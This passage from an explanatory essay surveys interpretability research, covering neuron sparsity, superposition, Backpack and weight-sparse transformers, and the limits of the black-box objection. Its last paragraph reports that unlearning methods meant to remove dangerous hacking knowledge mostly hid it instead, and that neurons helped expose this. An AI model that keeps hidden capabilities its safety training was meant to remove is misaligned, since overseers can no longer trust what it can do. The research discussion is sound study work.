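Two other critics went further. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who also worked on *AxBench*, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

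Hilton's 0.01% refers to how a whole model works, so it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which refers to individual parts. Understanding a whole model is difficult partly because it has so many parts. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen parts of each layer and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That still left 320 active neurons per layer for each word, not counting a part of the model they didn't alter.

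inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each word and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number it needed was about twenty times as high. As models grow, someone explaining a single word of output has more neurons to consider, even if each one is easy to describe.

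Even if the neurons were readable, the residual stream, the running total that carries information between them, would still need explaining. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlapping storage everywhere would cause too much interference, but that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the vectors in the residual stream still mix concepts.

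### Models built to be readable

Another way to avoid a black box is to train a deep model whose design makes it easier to understand. *Backpack Language Models* (2023), by John Hewitt and colleagues, describes one that is close to word2vec in spirit. Each word has 16 fixed vectors instead of one. To predict the next word, the model adds up the vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context:

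total = Σ (weight × sense vector)

A Backpack's scores for the next word are linear in a weighted sum of word vectors, 16 for each word, so one can calculate exactly how much each vector contributed. The model can change the weights for *good* after *not*, unlike a model that gives *good* the same score everywhere. Researchers can also edit the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues found that, for many occupations, one of the 16 carried much of the gender stereotype, and they reduced the bias by shrinking that vector.

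The Backpack design reduced ability only slightly. A Backpack with 170 million weights predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. But a transformer computes the Backpack's context weights, and that transformer is as hard to read as any other. A user can see that the model gave a certain sense of *bank* a high weight, but not why. The ordinary transformer used for comparison was also the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already an old model in 2023.

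In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the calculation itself readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, in some models all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron then has few enough connections for people to follow. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the string. For tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

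Gao and colleagues estimate that their readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability. They also had trouble making the models much larger while keeping them readable. Someone who wants to study a simple rule can accept these limits, but nobody could currently build a competitive chatbot this way.

Making a network easier to read doesn't always make it less capable. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, with improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The original design therefore caused some of the difficulty, though the same may not be true of language models.

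### What survives of the black-box objection

The claim that nobody can look inside a deep network is false for anyone who has its weights. They can read every activation, switch off any neuron and see what changes. The claim is true for people who can only send text to a company's model, but Henry points out that they are limited by access rather than by the technology. Outsiders also can't check whether the recent results hold for such models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

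Nobody, including the makers, can yet fully explain what is inside these models. Lindsey and colleagues could partly explain what the model did on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The 200 neurons for agreement cover one rule in a few kinds of sentence. Henry compares these models to a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Henry concludes that the worm isn't a black box, but the example also shows that a complete list of parts and connections can leave the main questions open for decades.

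For some of a deep network's answers, researchers can name the intermediate steps, change one and predict the new answer. The strong form of the objection, that such a network's answers can't be explained, therefore no longer holds. Whether partial explanation is enough depends on the use. A bank that has to explain every mortgage decision can't rely on a method that gives insight into a quarter of cases, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model uses one particular concept needs much less.

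Partial explanations already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.
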